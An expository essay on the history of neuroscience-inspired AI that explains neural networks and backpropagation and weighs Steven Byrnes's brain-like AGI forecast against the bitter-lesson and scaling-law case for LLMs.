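# The track record of neuroscience-inspired AI as evidence about future AI systems

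## What it means for AI to be inspired by the brain, or to resemble it

Neuroscience-inspired AI is the practice of building AI with ideas from the study of brains and animal learning. The practice is about as old as the computer. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical account of networks of simplified nerve cells. According to *NeuroAI*, an essay in The Transmitter on the shared history of neuroscience and AI, theirs was the only paper John von Neumann cited in his 1945 report on the design of EDVAC, an early computer. Some ideas from brain research are now part of almost every AI system in use, but many projects that tried to copy the brain closely have had little effect on AI.

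Nobody knows whether transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution, will work the way a brain does. The track record of neuroscience-inspired AI provides some evidence, but it is easy to misread without knowing roughly how brains and artificial networks work.

### Neurons, networks and training

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Signals reach it at junctions called synapses, some of which make it more likely to fire and others less likely. When the balance of inputs crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down its output fibre to the next cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and most neuroscientists think those changes are the main physical basis of learning and memory.

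An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic that keeps a few of these features. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, which plays the part of a synapse's strength, adds up the results together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 2, the sum is 0.5 − 2 + 2, so the output is 0.5. The function f has to be nonlinear, meaning its graph is not a straight line. If f were linear, any number of layers of these neurons could compute no more than a single weighted sum.

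Training is the search for good weights. The usual method, gradient descent, begins with random weights and a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. For each weight, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

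Here η sets the step size. Suppose the neuron above should have given 1.5 instead of 0.5, and let the loss be half the squared error. With η = 0.1, one step changes the weights to 0.6 and −0.8 and the constant to 2.1. The output rises to 1.1, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.08.

In a many-layered network, a weight near the input affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation therefore applies the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. One backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, even if there are billions.

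Unlike gradient descent as just described, reinforcement learning doesn't need someone to supply the right answer. The system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and comes to favour the actions that led to more reward over time. A rule called the reward function sets the reward. For a chess program, it might give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns a model of its world, which it can use to predict the likely results of an action before taking it.

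A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the training program adjusts the network's weights to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After a great many repetitions, the network can write, translate and answer questions. Developers then train it further, including by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and give the reward.

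The parts of the brain that matter most to the argument are the cortex, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and people depend on it for detailed perception, language and planning. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized structure at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the heart and lungs going, and runs reflexes such as blinking. In the series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the cortex runs a large-scale learning algorithm, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold specific reflexes produced by evolution.

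### Origin and resemblance

An AI method is brain-inspired if its inventors drew on findings about brains or animal learning. It can resemble the brain whether or not it was inspired by it, because resemblance depends only on how the two mechanisms compare.

Today's neural networks have a well-documented origin in brain research. Donald Hebb argued in 1949 that learning takes place at the synapse, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network that learned from data by changing its connections. The perceptron itself did not last, but according to The Transmitter, the idea that connections are the adjustable part of a network is still central to AI. However, the rule that now adjusts them, backpropagation, has no known counterpart in the brain. In the usual mathematical form of Hebb's proposal, a connection grows in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides,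 so the rule uses only information available at the synapse. Backpropagation requires each connection to receive an error signal that depends on the exact strength of all the connections downstream of it. Synapses mostly carry signals one way, and neuroscientists have not found a channel in the brain that delivers such a signal in that form, though some suspect that the brain approximates it by other means. Convolutional networks, whose layout came from a model of the visual cortex, also learn by backpropagation.

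AI can also resemble the brain without being copied from it. Engineers devised distributional reinforcement learning to improve game-playing programs. The method predicts a range of possible rewards instead of an average, and neuroscientists later reported a similar pattern in the dopamine neurons of mice.

This distinction affects how to interpret both failures and successes. If a well-funded project copies the cortex in detail and produces nothing useful, that is evidence against copying as a way of inventing things. It is much weaker evidence against the prediction that successful AI will end up resembling the cortex, because engineers might reach a similar design without copying. Similarly, a network's adjustable connections may come from a 1949 theory, but that gives no particular reason to expect the network's successors to be more like brains than it is.

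### Four levels of resemblance

Even the plain question "does this system resemble a brain?" has several answers, depending on where one looks.

The hardware that runs LLMs works differently from the brain. Brain cells communicate by spikes at irregular moments, and they store and process information in the same tissue. The processors that run LLMs do arithmetic on large blocks of numbers in step with a clock, and use much of their energy moving those numbers to and from memory. Neuromorphic chips are designed to work more like the brain, with circuits that imitate neurons and synapses.

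Wiring is the pattern of what connects to what. Areas of the cortex typically connect back to the areas that send them signals, so activity circulates. An LLM instead passes signals one way through a stack of layers, and reuses its earlier output mainly by taking the text it has produced so far as input.

An AI system can also be compared with the brain by its learning algorithm, meaning the rule that changes the connections, the signals that drive the rule, and when it operates. Developers normally freeze an LLM's weights before release, whereas synapses keep changing throughout life.

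The last level is the source of goals. Animals have innate sources of reward and aversion, such as hunger, pain and social instincts, and much of what a person wants develops from them. An LLM has no hypothalamus to help produce such drives, and its tendencies come from the human writing it was trained on and from what its developers rewarded afterwards.

Evidence about one level of resemblance need not apply to another. Engineers can train an ordinary network by backpropagation and then run it on a spiking chip, or simulate spiking neurons on an ordinary processor. A commercial failure of spiking chips would therefore show little about whether future AI will learn as the cortex does. The distinction between learning and goals matters more for safety. Byrnes expects an AI with brain-like learning to have motives quite unlike a person's, unless its builders deliberately prevent this. The learning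 algorithm may be the same, but programmers write the reward function, and they need not model it on human drives.

Byrnes also gives the levels very unequal weight. When a reader asked whether certain network designs would count as brain-like, Byrnes replied that such details are too low-level to matter much for safety, and that the training signal and how it is calculated matter far more. Someone interested in computing costs would reasonably rank the levels differently.

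The levels are not wholly independent, though. If the brain's way of learning were feasible only on brain-like hardware, the success or failure of neuromorphic chips would also be evidence about learning. A common version of this worry is that conventional hardware would use too much energy, since the brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Byrnes responds that a machine using a thousand times as much power would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, well below the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25 at the time. Electricity would therefore be affordable, at least for a machine that can do a person's job. The calculation does not settle whether conventional chips can run the brain's algorithms at a useful speed, which depends on what those algorithms are.

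### Brain-like, prosaic and other designs

Most of the argument about resemblance concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people and groups of people do. Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* sorts possible AGI designs into three classes. Brain-like AGI would use the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence and would be able to do what people do for the same underlying reasons. Prosaic AGI would be built like today's leading deep learning systems. The third class, "other", covers everything else. The definition of brain-like AGI deliberately ignores origin, so a design could qualify whether researchers reverse-engineered the brain's algorithms or reinvented them independently.

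Byrnes does not expect the eventual design to fit neatly into one class, and compares it to the history of flight. The Wright brothers studied large soaring birds closely, but left out the flapping, took the propeller from airships and added much of their own. Someone in 1870 who predicted a machine like a bird would have been partly right, as would someone who predicted one like an airship.

Whole brain emulation and neuromorphic hardware are easy to confuse with brain-like AGI. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular brain and simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, including its memories and drives. In principle, this could succeed without anyone understanding how the brain thinks. Building brain-like AGI requires understanding some of how the brain thinks, or reinventing it by luck, and the resulting program would not start with any person's memories. Neuromorphic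 hardware resembles the brain at the level of circuits, but the programs it runs need not be brain-like. A neuromorphic chip could be used only to recognise spoken commands, for example. Brain-like AGI also doesn't require this hardware, since it could run on ordinary processors.

The boundary between brain-like and prosaic AI is less clear. Byrnes's rough test is whether a system does actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions and another learns to estimate how much reward will follow. Byrnes concedes that this family is large and varied, and that some of its members would not behave as the series predicts. Some people reject the boundary altogether because they think brains already work by much the same principles as current machine learning. If they are right, prosaic and brain-like AI are neighbouring parts of one class.

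The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are LLMs trained further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an LLM that was pretrained and then trained further, and the material Anthropic reviewed included reinforcement learning environments.

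These systems are prosaic by Byrnes's classification, and people disagree about whether any of them is already an AGI. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. Byrnes holds that LLMs fall well short of AGI, and gives the example of founding a company and building it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. Byrnes last revised that passage in June 2026, three months before Astra came out, so it does not assess the newest models, but the test is still demanding. Byrnes also puts the chance that a sufficiently brain-like AGI will eventually arrive at well over one half. If Brockman is right, a prosaic design reached AGI first, but Byrnes's forecast could still hold because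 the more capable systems that follow may use a different design.

What has brain research given AI, and at which of the four levels? Does that history support any prediction about future systems, given that borrowing from the brain and resembling it can each happen without the other? These questions matter for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. Researchers who expect a cortex-like learner with programmed drives have reason to study how drives shape a learner's goals, while those who expect the descendants of LLMs have more reason to study existing models.

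## The case that future AI will pair a cortex-like learner with innate drives

Steven Byrnes expects researchers to eventually build an AGI from two parts that the human brain also has: a large learner that starts with no useful knowledge, and a smaller set of fixed rules that determine what the learner finds rewarding. The AGI's rules could differ from the human ones. His forecast combines a theory of how the brain works with an argument that AI developers will arrive at the same design, so one can accept the theory but reject the forecast. Byrnes presents the theory as his current belief, not as settled neuroscience, and says that neuroscientists never have a consensus.

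### A learner and the circuits that steer it

Byrnes divides the brain by whether each part learns from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its output is useless to the animal until the part has learned from experience, as with an artificial network that starts with random weights. He assigns more than 90% of the human brain's volume to a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum (a structure beneath the cortex). The hypothalamus and brainstem make up most of the "steering subsystem", whose circuits the genome largely specifies.

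A part of the brain that learns from scratch still has innate structure. The genome specifies which areas connect to which, what learning rules they use and how fast they learn. It doesn't specify the billions or trillions of adjustable values, probably synapse strengths, that store what the animal knows. Learning from scratch is also narrower than plasticity, the neuroscientists' word for any lasting change in the brain. Byrnes thinks some lasting changes in the hypothalamus are like a video game's record of the player's health and inventory, which changes without the game learning anything.

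The steering subsystem controls some behavior without the learner. Mice have a brainstem circuit that responds to an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and it connects directly to a circuit for running away. A mouse that had to learn this response by trial and error might die before learning it. The steering subsystem also supplies the signals that train the learner, above all reward. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why squirrels and people learn such different things with roughly similar cortices. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status.

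Byrnes considers the "triune brain" theory rubbish, though his scheme resembles it. That theory, popular in the 1960s and 1970s, put a reptilian core under an emotional layer and a rational one. The earliest vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex half a billion years ago, so neither of his subsystems is newer than the other. He also thinks the wish for justice depends on innate drives just as hunger does, so he rejects the idea that a person's better motives come from the cortex and base urges from the brainstem.

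### How a drive attaches to a learned idea

The steering subsystem has no concepts like "colleague" or "debt." Adam Marblestone, who works on both neuroscience and AI, gives the example in Asterisk of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. Innate circuitry produces the unpleasant feeling, but "admired scientist" is a learned idea. The genome can't specify a connection from the neurons for that idea to the circuit for shame, because which neurons will represent the idea depends on what the person learns.

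Byrnes's solution is a set of learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each takes input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal in the steering subsystem, such as the signal for crying, for goosebumps or for a sweet taste. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum. They work in a loop with the cortex and the steering subsystem:

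1. The cortex forms a thought, for example a plan to eat a sweet that lies within reach. What the person perceives and knows limits which thoughts are possible.
2. The Thought Assessors respond to the pattern of activity that makes up the thought. One predicts a sweet taste. Another predicts valence, Byrnes's word for how good or bad the thought is overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and the surroundings. It releases hormones, triggers reflexes and sets the final valence.
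4. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control the muscles. If it is low, the thought fades and the cortex forms another.
5. The Thought Assessors adjust to match the signals that the steering subsystem actually produced, and the cortex becomes more likely to form thoughts with high valence. The cortex also improves its model of the world by predicting what the senses will report next.

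The final valence can differ from the learned prediction, and an experiment on rats suggests why this must be possible. The rats learned that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they shrank from the lever. Researchers then deprived them of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went eagerly towards it, although nothing pleasant had ever followed it. A single learned value for the lever would have kept them away. In Byrnes's reading, one Thought Assessor still predicted a bad outcome while another predicted the taste of salt, and the steering subsystem set the valence high because it also had a signal of salt shortage.

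In reinforcement learning terms, the cortex is both the actor and the model, and the predictor of valence is the critic. Reinforcement turns hunger into a desire for lunch at a certain restaurant, and planning turns that desire into a walk to the bus. Byrnes calls this "model-based reinforcement learning," but he uses the term loosely, as he thinks the brain's algorithm is too odd to count as the textbook kind. In the textbook kind, reward depends only on actions and the state of the world, while in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

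Byrnes works through a full example in *A Theory of Laughter*, last revised in December 2024. He starts from the old idea that laughter, like a dog's play bow, signals play and keeps a mock fight from turning into a real one. He then proposes that a person laughs when there is some sign of danger, a stronger sign of safety, and company, a rule that circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem could carry out.

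When a parent tickles a baby's neck, the touch sets off a startle response, the parent's familiar presence produces a stronger calming signal, and the baby laughs. Thirty years later, an old friend teases the same person about a failed driving test. The steering subsystem has no representation of driving tests, but one Thought Assessor has learned to predict a racing heart from threats to the person's standing, and another has learned to predict calm from this friend's company. Their predictions give the steering subsystem the same combination of mild alarm and stronger reassurance that the tickling did, so the person laughs. The laugh then helps train the cortex to classify such teasing as friendly.

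The rule explains why people can't tickle themselves, since their own touch doesn't startle them, and why rough tickling stops being fun when the signs of danger outweigh the signs of safety. The rule also doesn't require a joke, which fits Robert Provine's observations of laughter in public places. His assistants judged only 10 to 20% of the remarks just before a laugh to be even remotely humorous.

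However, Byrnes can't say which neurons carry out the rule, and suspects that nobody has studied them. He also admits that he could explain away most counterexamples, because "danger" and "safety" are only rough names for the signals he has in mind. Evidence from patients gives the theory partial support. According to BrainFacts' *No Laughing (Gray) Matter*, people with gelastic epilepsy, who have seizures of laughter, often have damage in the hypothalamus or at the front ends of the frontal or temporal lobes. Of these regions, only the hypothalamus belongs to the steering subsystem. Haseltine's *The Purpose of Laughter* describes a review that concludes that the brain produces spontaneous and conversational laughter by different routes. Byrnes allows for some voluntary control, so his rule could still be right about spontaneous laughter. It is less clear that the rule covers polite laughter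 in conversation, which is where Provine's figures come from.

### Which drives a machine would have

Byrnes doesn't expect programmers to reproduce the whole hypothalamus, because he thinks an AGI would need only the drives without which a learner that starts from nothing never becomes intelligent. His main candidate is curiosity. Another is an attraction to human speech and activity, because a learner with undirected curiosity might spend its time on patterns in the clouds. He thinks an AGI could do without human social instincts, since some sociopaths understand science and carry out elaborate plans as well as anyone. He also expects programmers to invent dangerous drives that no animal has, such as one for increasing a bank balance, because that is the obvious way to get a machine to make money.

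Byrnes argues that an AGI would need a reward function, and his example is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by model-based reinforcement learning. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever. This shows only that a reinforcement learner needs a reward. An LLM gets much of its ability from predicting text, before it receives any reward for its actions, so the example should persuade only readers who already expect AGI to be mainly a reinforcement learner.

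### From the cortex to a forecast

The argument for this kind of AI starts from the uniformity of the cortex. The human cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers and similar types of neuron, and Byrnes infers that more or less the same learning algorithm runs throughout. Rewiring experiments on newborn ferrets support this inference. When neuroscientists redirected signals from the ferrets' eyes into the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, it came to respond to visual features. The visual cortex also processes echoes in some blind people who navigate by them.

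Specialists still disagree about how uniform the cortex is. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk from CBMM, a brain research centre at MIT, examines the theory that every part of the cortex works on one principle. The speaker expected listeners to object that nobody believes this, so he quoted people who seem to. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that cortical areas share a basic learning method but differ in their settings and connections. Byrnes's argument needs little more than that, since he already allows for the genome setting both.

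He supports the claim that the cortex is uniform with an argument from the size of the genome. Humans have about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a biology institute in New York, reports an estimate that the structure of the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, some 360,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections one by one, and can hold only compact instructions for how a brain grows and learns.

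The genome's size only loosely limits how complicated the recipe can be. A minimal program for training a language model takes a few hundred lines of code, so 800 megabytes could hold a general method plus a vast number of special-purpose tricks. Even a short recipe can be very hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

As his next premise, Byrnes argues that human brains have changed little in design since the split from chimpanzees, yet people have used them to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the savannah. Rockets are a better example than farming, which is his weakest, because foragers had long encouraged useful plants and burned land to attract game.

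A more serious objection is that human achievements are due to culture. In lecture slides, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that animals learn about as well as people, who have better starting assumptions because they inherit a culture. If so, human achievements reveal less about the algorithm in any one brain. Byrnes would answer that brains had to create the culture. Deaf children in Nicaragua, for instance, developed a sign language with its own grammar although nobody had taught them a grammatical language. This shows that people contribute something to language beyond what they are taught, but that could be either a general learning algorithm or an ability specific to language.

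Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm nobody has yet written down can reach AGI. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do, and the programs based on them are toys. If one of the theories were correct and complete, he says, it would yield a program that could do whatever the cortex does. His conclusion assumes that AI doesn't already have the cortex's learning method. The cortex shows that a physical system can learn to do science, but deep learning may already use something close to the same method, in which case AI is missing something other than the learning algorithm.

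Finally, people have to find the algorithm. Byrnes thinks it could still be undiscovered even though it would be worth so much money. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but gives examples that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, as a reminder that an undiscovered answer need not be complicated. He expects people to make the discovery, with LLMs helping only in the way that search engines and code editors do.

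Even if all the premises are true, they show only that brain-like AGI is possible and that people will probably discover how to build it. Transformative AI will take that form only if LLMs also fall short, which Byrnes is convinced they will.

### How firm the numbers are

Byrnes puts the chance of a sufficiently brain-like AGI at well over one half. His estimate reflects how persuasive he finds the premises, so someone who doubts one of them has no reason to adopt it.

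He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time. He points out that LLMs went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that deep learning was a backwater as late as 2012, so even the short end of the range leaves time for a new approach to take over. He doubts that anyone will succeed in under five years, given where researchers are now. Building a good enough steering subsystem might take a competent researcher a couple of tries or many years, and scaling up and debugging the whole system perhaps a couple of years more. These considerations make a wide range of dates plausible, but they do little to favour 5 to 25 years over, say, 10 to 50.

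His estimate of computing power is bolder and has less argument behind it. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, would need

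2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 23 days. Byrnes separately guesses that training will take a couple of weeks on hardware of roughly that kind, so his figures are at least consistent. But he declines to defend the thousandfold saving where he states it, and refers readers to another piece for some of the reasoning.

Counting synapses gives a much higher estimate. The brain has around 100 trillion, and if each corresponded to a one-byte weight, the weights would fill 100 terabytes, about three thousand times the memory of a large gaming card. For Byrnes to be right, the brain must store its useful knowledge very wastefully, or a machine must get by with far less of it. Even if AGI turns out to need a data centre, he could still be right that its design will be brain-like.

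Byrnes also guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results of the new approach to superintelligence. He does argue for this guess, by analogy with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it is hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but making it far better than any human then takes little extra work. The analogy is suggestive, but board games have exact rules and a final score, and most of what an AGI would have to learn has neither.

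### Whether the cortex starts from scratch

Many researchers reject the claim that the cortex begins with no useful content. In 2019 Zador argued that animals owe most of their abilities to wiring specified by the genome and only a little to clever learning. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory reports his view that people, too, are born with circuits ready for language. His slides cite evidence from the human cortex, which has an area specialised for faces and language areas that lie in much the same places from person to person. Researchers who train laboratory animals also have to adapt each task to the animal's instincts.

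Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single system and never considers that the cortex may differ radically from the brainstem. This reply accounts for much of the evidence from instinct. If a newborn animal's abilities come from its brainstem, the theory of two subsystems predicts them. The reply accounts less well for the face and language areas, which are in the cortex.

Byrnes cites evidence that the human brainstem directs a newborn's attention to faces and speech, which would give the cortex plenty of examples to learn from. The innate layout of connections could then explain why the face area develops where it does. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that shows how simple innate biases like this could lead to more complex learning. The model starts with one innate detector for faces and one for events in which one thing makes another move. It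 learns what hands look like from those movements, then uses hands and faces together to determine where people are looking.

Zador's laboratory also tested how much innate ability a small genome could carry. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023) treats the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's connections, which keeps the important patterns and loses detail. The researchers compressed the weights of standard networks by several orders of magnitude. Networks built from the compressed description performed almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. The tests included image recognition and the video game *Space Invaders*, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The compression also helped networks learn new tasks, but only on complex problems.

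This result weakens the argument from the size of the genome. A genome too small to list every connection may still be large enough to give the cortex a good start, so its size alone can't show that the cortex learns from scratch. But the experiment shows only that a genome could do this, not that the human genome does. The task it encodes must also stay the same over many generations, so evolution could have prepared the cortex in this way to recognise faces but not to do calculus.

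Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker argue that the mind contains many specialised innate modules, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem. Byrnes shares their interest in what evolution built into people, but he puts most of it in the steering subsystem. The rewired ferrets are evidence against the strongest version of the modular view, in which each patch of cortex can do only its own job. But cortical areas have regular positions, which suggests that the genome contributes more than a learning rule.

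Other researchers describe "evolutionary pretraining", comparing the cortex at birth to a network that has already gone through a first round of training. Byrnes objects that animals seem to have separate pathways for innate responses and for learning. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which produces innate reactions. Mammals similarly have both a visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual centre in the brainstem. Byrnes explains the duplication with the example of an animal that must flee a diving bird, which it sees as an expanding dark shape. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, no particular neuron in it reliably represents that shape, so the genome can't specify which neuron to connect to the circuit for running away. It can connect a separate, innate detector to that circuit instead.

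This is good evidence that innate reactions don't rely on the cortex, but the brain could have two visual systems for other reasons. The superior colliculus responds before the cortex has finished processing a scene, and evolution might have kept it for its speed alone. So a pretrained cortex could exist alongside a fast innate pathway.

The dispute affects what engineers would have to copy. If the cortex begins with a lot of useful content, a machine that copied only the cortex's learning rule would learn more slowly than a child does. Developers would have to supply that content some other way, perhaps by pretraining on text, and the result would look more like today's LLMs than Byrnes expects.

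### Evidence for the steering circuits

If the cortex is a general learner, it should be less intricate than the hypothalamus and brainstem, which would hold many specific instincts. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues published an atlas of cell types in the mouse brain. According to Marblestone, they found a disproportionate number of the types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He takes this as support for Byrnes, because a general learner can repeat the same few components, while a collection of instincts needs many special ones.

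That fits, but a count of cell types is indirect evidence. These regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many kinds of cell whether or not the cortex learns from scratch. A small number of cell types also doesn't rule out innate wiring, since the same kinds of neuron can connect in different ways.

Experiments on social behaviour give more direct support for innate drives. Marblestone cites a study from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard that identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase contact when mice are reunited. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found another hypothalamic circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. So the hypothalamus handles some social needs as well as hunger and thirst. But these studies don't show how a drive becomes attached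 to an idea as abstract as professional reputation, which the Thought Assessors are meant to explain.

Songbirds come closer to that. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note is closer to the memorised song or further from it, so the reward depends on a comparison with something the bird has learned. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate instead of practising alone. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, much as a brain with many Thought Assessors would need. Marblestone finds these results encouraging but says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated. He thinks a proper test would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

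### Where LeCun and Marblestone part from Byrnes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, proposed a similar design in 2022 as a route to more capable machines. It has a world model that predicts the effects of possible actions, an actor that looks for actions with good predicted effects, and a cost module that measures how undesirable a situation is. One part of the cost module, the "intrinsic cost", is hard-wired and plays the role of pain, hunger and other basic drives. The other part, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The intrinsic cost corresponds roughly to Byrnes's steering subsystem, and the critic to the Thought Assessor for valence.

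LeCun agrees with Byrnes that LLMs are not the way to AGI. He is a prominent engineer, so his choice of this arrangement is some evidence that others will choose it too. It isn't independent evidence that the arrangement works, since LeCun draws on neuroscience and no AGI has come from the design. He also wants the machine to learn mainly by prediction, with as little reinforcement learning as possible, while Byrnes makes reinforcement learning central. LeCun's critic predicts a single overall cost, whereas Byrnes's model has hundreds of predictors for different signals. LeCun thinks engineers can write hard-wired costs that keep such a machine safe, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

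Marblestone agrees with Byrnes more about the brain than about AI. In 2016 he had already suggested that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which train different parts of the cortex. But he thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules and have neglected training signals, whereas Byrnes thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is still undiscovered. If Marblestone is right, the next advance might be a fairly ordinary deep network with a much richer reward function. Such a system would have built-in drives and a general learner, as Byrnes predicts, but building it would not require discovering a new algorithm in the cortex.

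Marblestone also grants that many AI researchers think large enough LLMs will need neither continual learning nor a separate world model. If those researchers are right, he writes, Byrnes's account of the brain is of little use for AI safety.

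## The case that scaled deep learning needs no further help from the brain

Many AI researchers expect developers to get from today's LLMs to AGI with more computation, more data and ordinary engineering, without any essential contribution from neuroscience. Byrnes disagrees, but he estimates that over 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

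The case has four premises. General methods that can use more computation beat methods with a lot of built-in structure. Today's recipe for LLMs owes little to neuroscience. That recipe keeps improving as developers scale it up. If it lacks something, engineers will find it, perhaps with AI doing much of the work. Proponents can still grant that the artificial neuron came from brain research, since they claim only that AI needs no more such help.

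### The bitter lesson

The first premise is usually called the bitter lesson, after an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation win in the long run, because computation keeps getting cheaper. When researchers build what they know into a program, it improves for a while, but then progress levels off and a simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it.

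Most computer-chess researchers of the 1990s tried to encode what strong players understand, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on examining a huge number of possible moves. The same happened in Go 20 years later, except that the winning program also learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced their hand-designed feature detectors with deep networks.

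These cases are good evidence against hand-coding knowledge of a task, but weaker evidence about neuroscience, because chess strategy and phonemes are not findings about how neurons learn. Sutton's warning against building in "how we think we think" is about introspection. Marblestone, in Asterisk, gives a broader version of the lesson, that simple methods with enough computation and data also beat details copied from the brain.

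Computer vision partly supports the broader form of the argument. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still build in convolution, an idea that came from the visual cortex. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google replaced most of that structure with a transformer, the general network design behind LLMs. With about 1.3 million training images, the transformer did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million it matched or beat them. The structure borrowed from the brain helped only when data were scarce.

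Even the broader form is compatible with a simple learning algorithm in the cortex. Sutton advises building in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complicated contents of the world, and a cortex that learns from scratch would be one. His advice conflicts more with Zador's view of the brain, in which the genome supplies much of the content, at least if engineers had to write that content by hand. Innate drives don't clearly conflict with the advice, because although a programmer has to build them in, they set the learner's goals rather than describe the world.

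Sutton himself expects future AI to be closer to an animal than to an LLM. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he calls having a goal the essence of intelligence and says that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He also says that the bitter lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

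### Scaling laws and the people who rely on them

A year after Sutton's essay, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI put numbers on the value of computation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss L in predicting text. When they used the computation C efficiently, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05

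C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The improvement is slow, but it was regular over many orders of magnitude. For a given size, the network's shape, such as its depth, made little difference. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments of training text, outperformed a model four times its size trained on 300 billion fragments, using about the same computation.

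A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but nobody can use it to work out how low the loss must be before a model could run a company. In practice, scaling laws gave companies a reason to spend more without waiting for a new idea.

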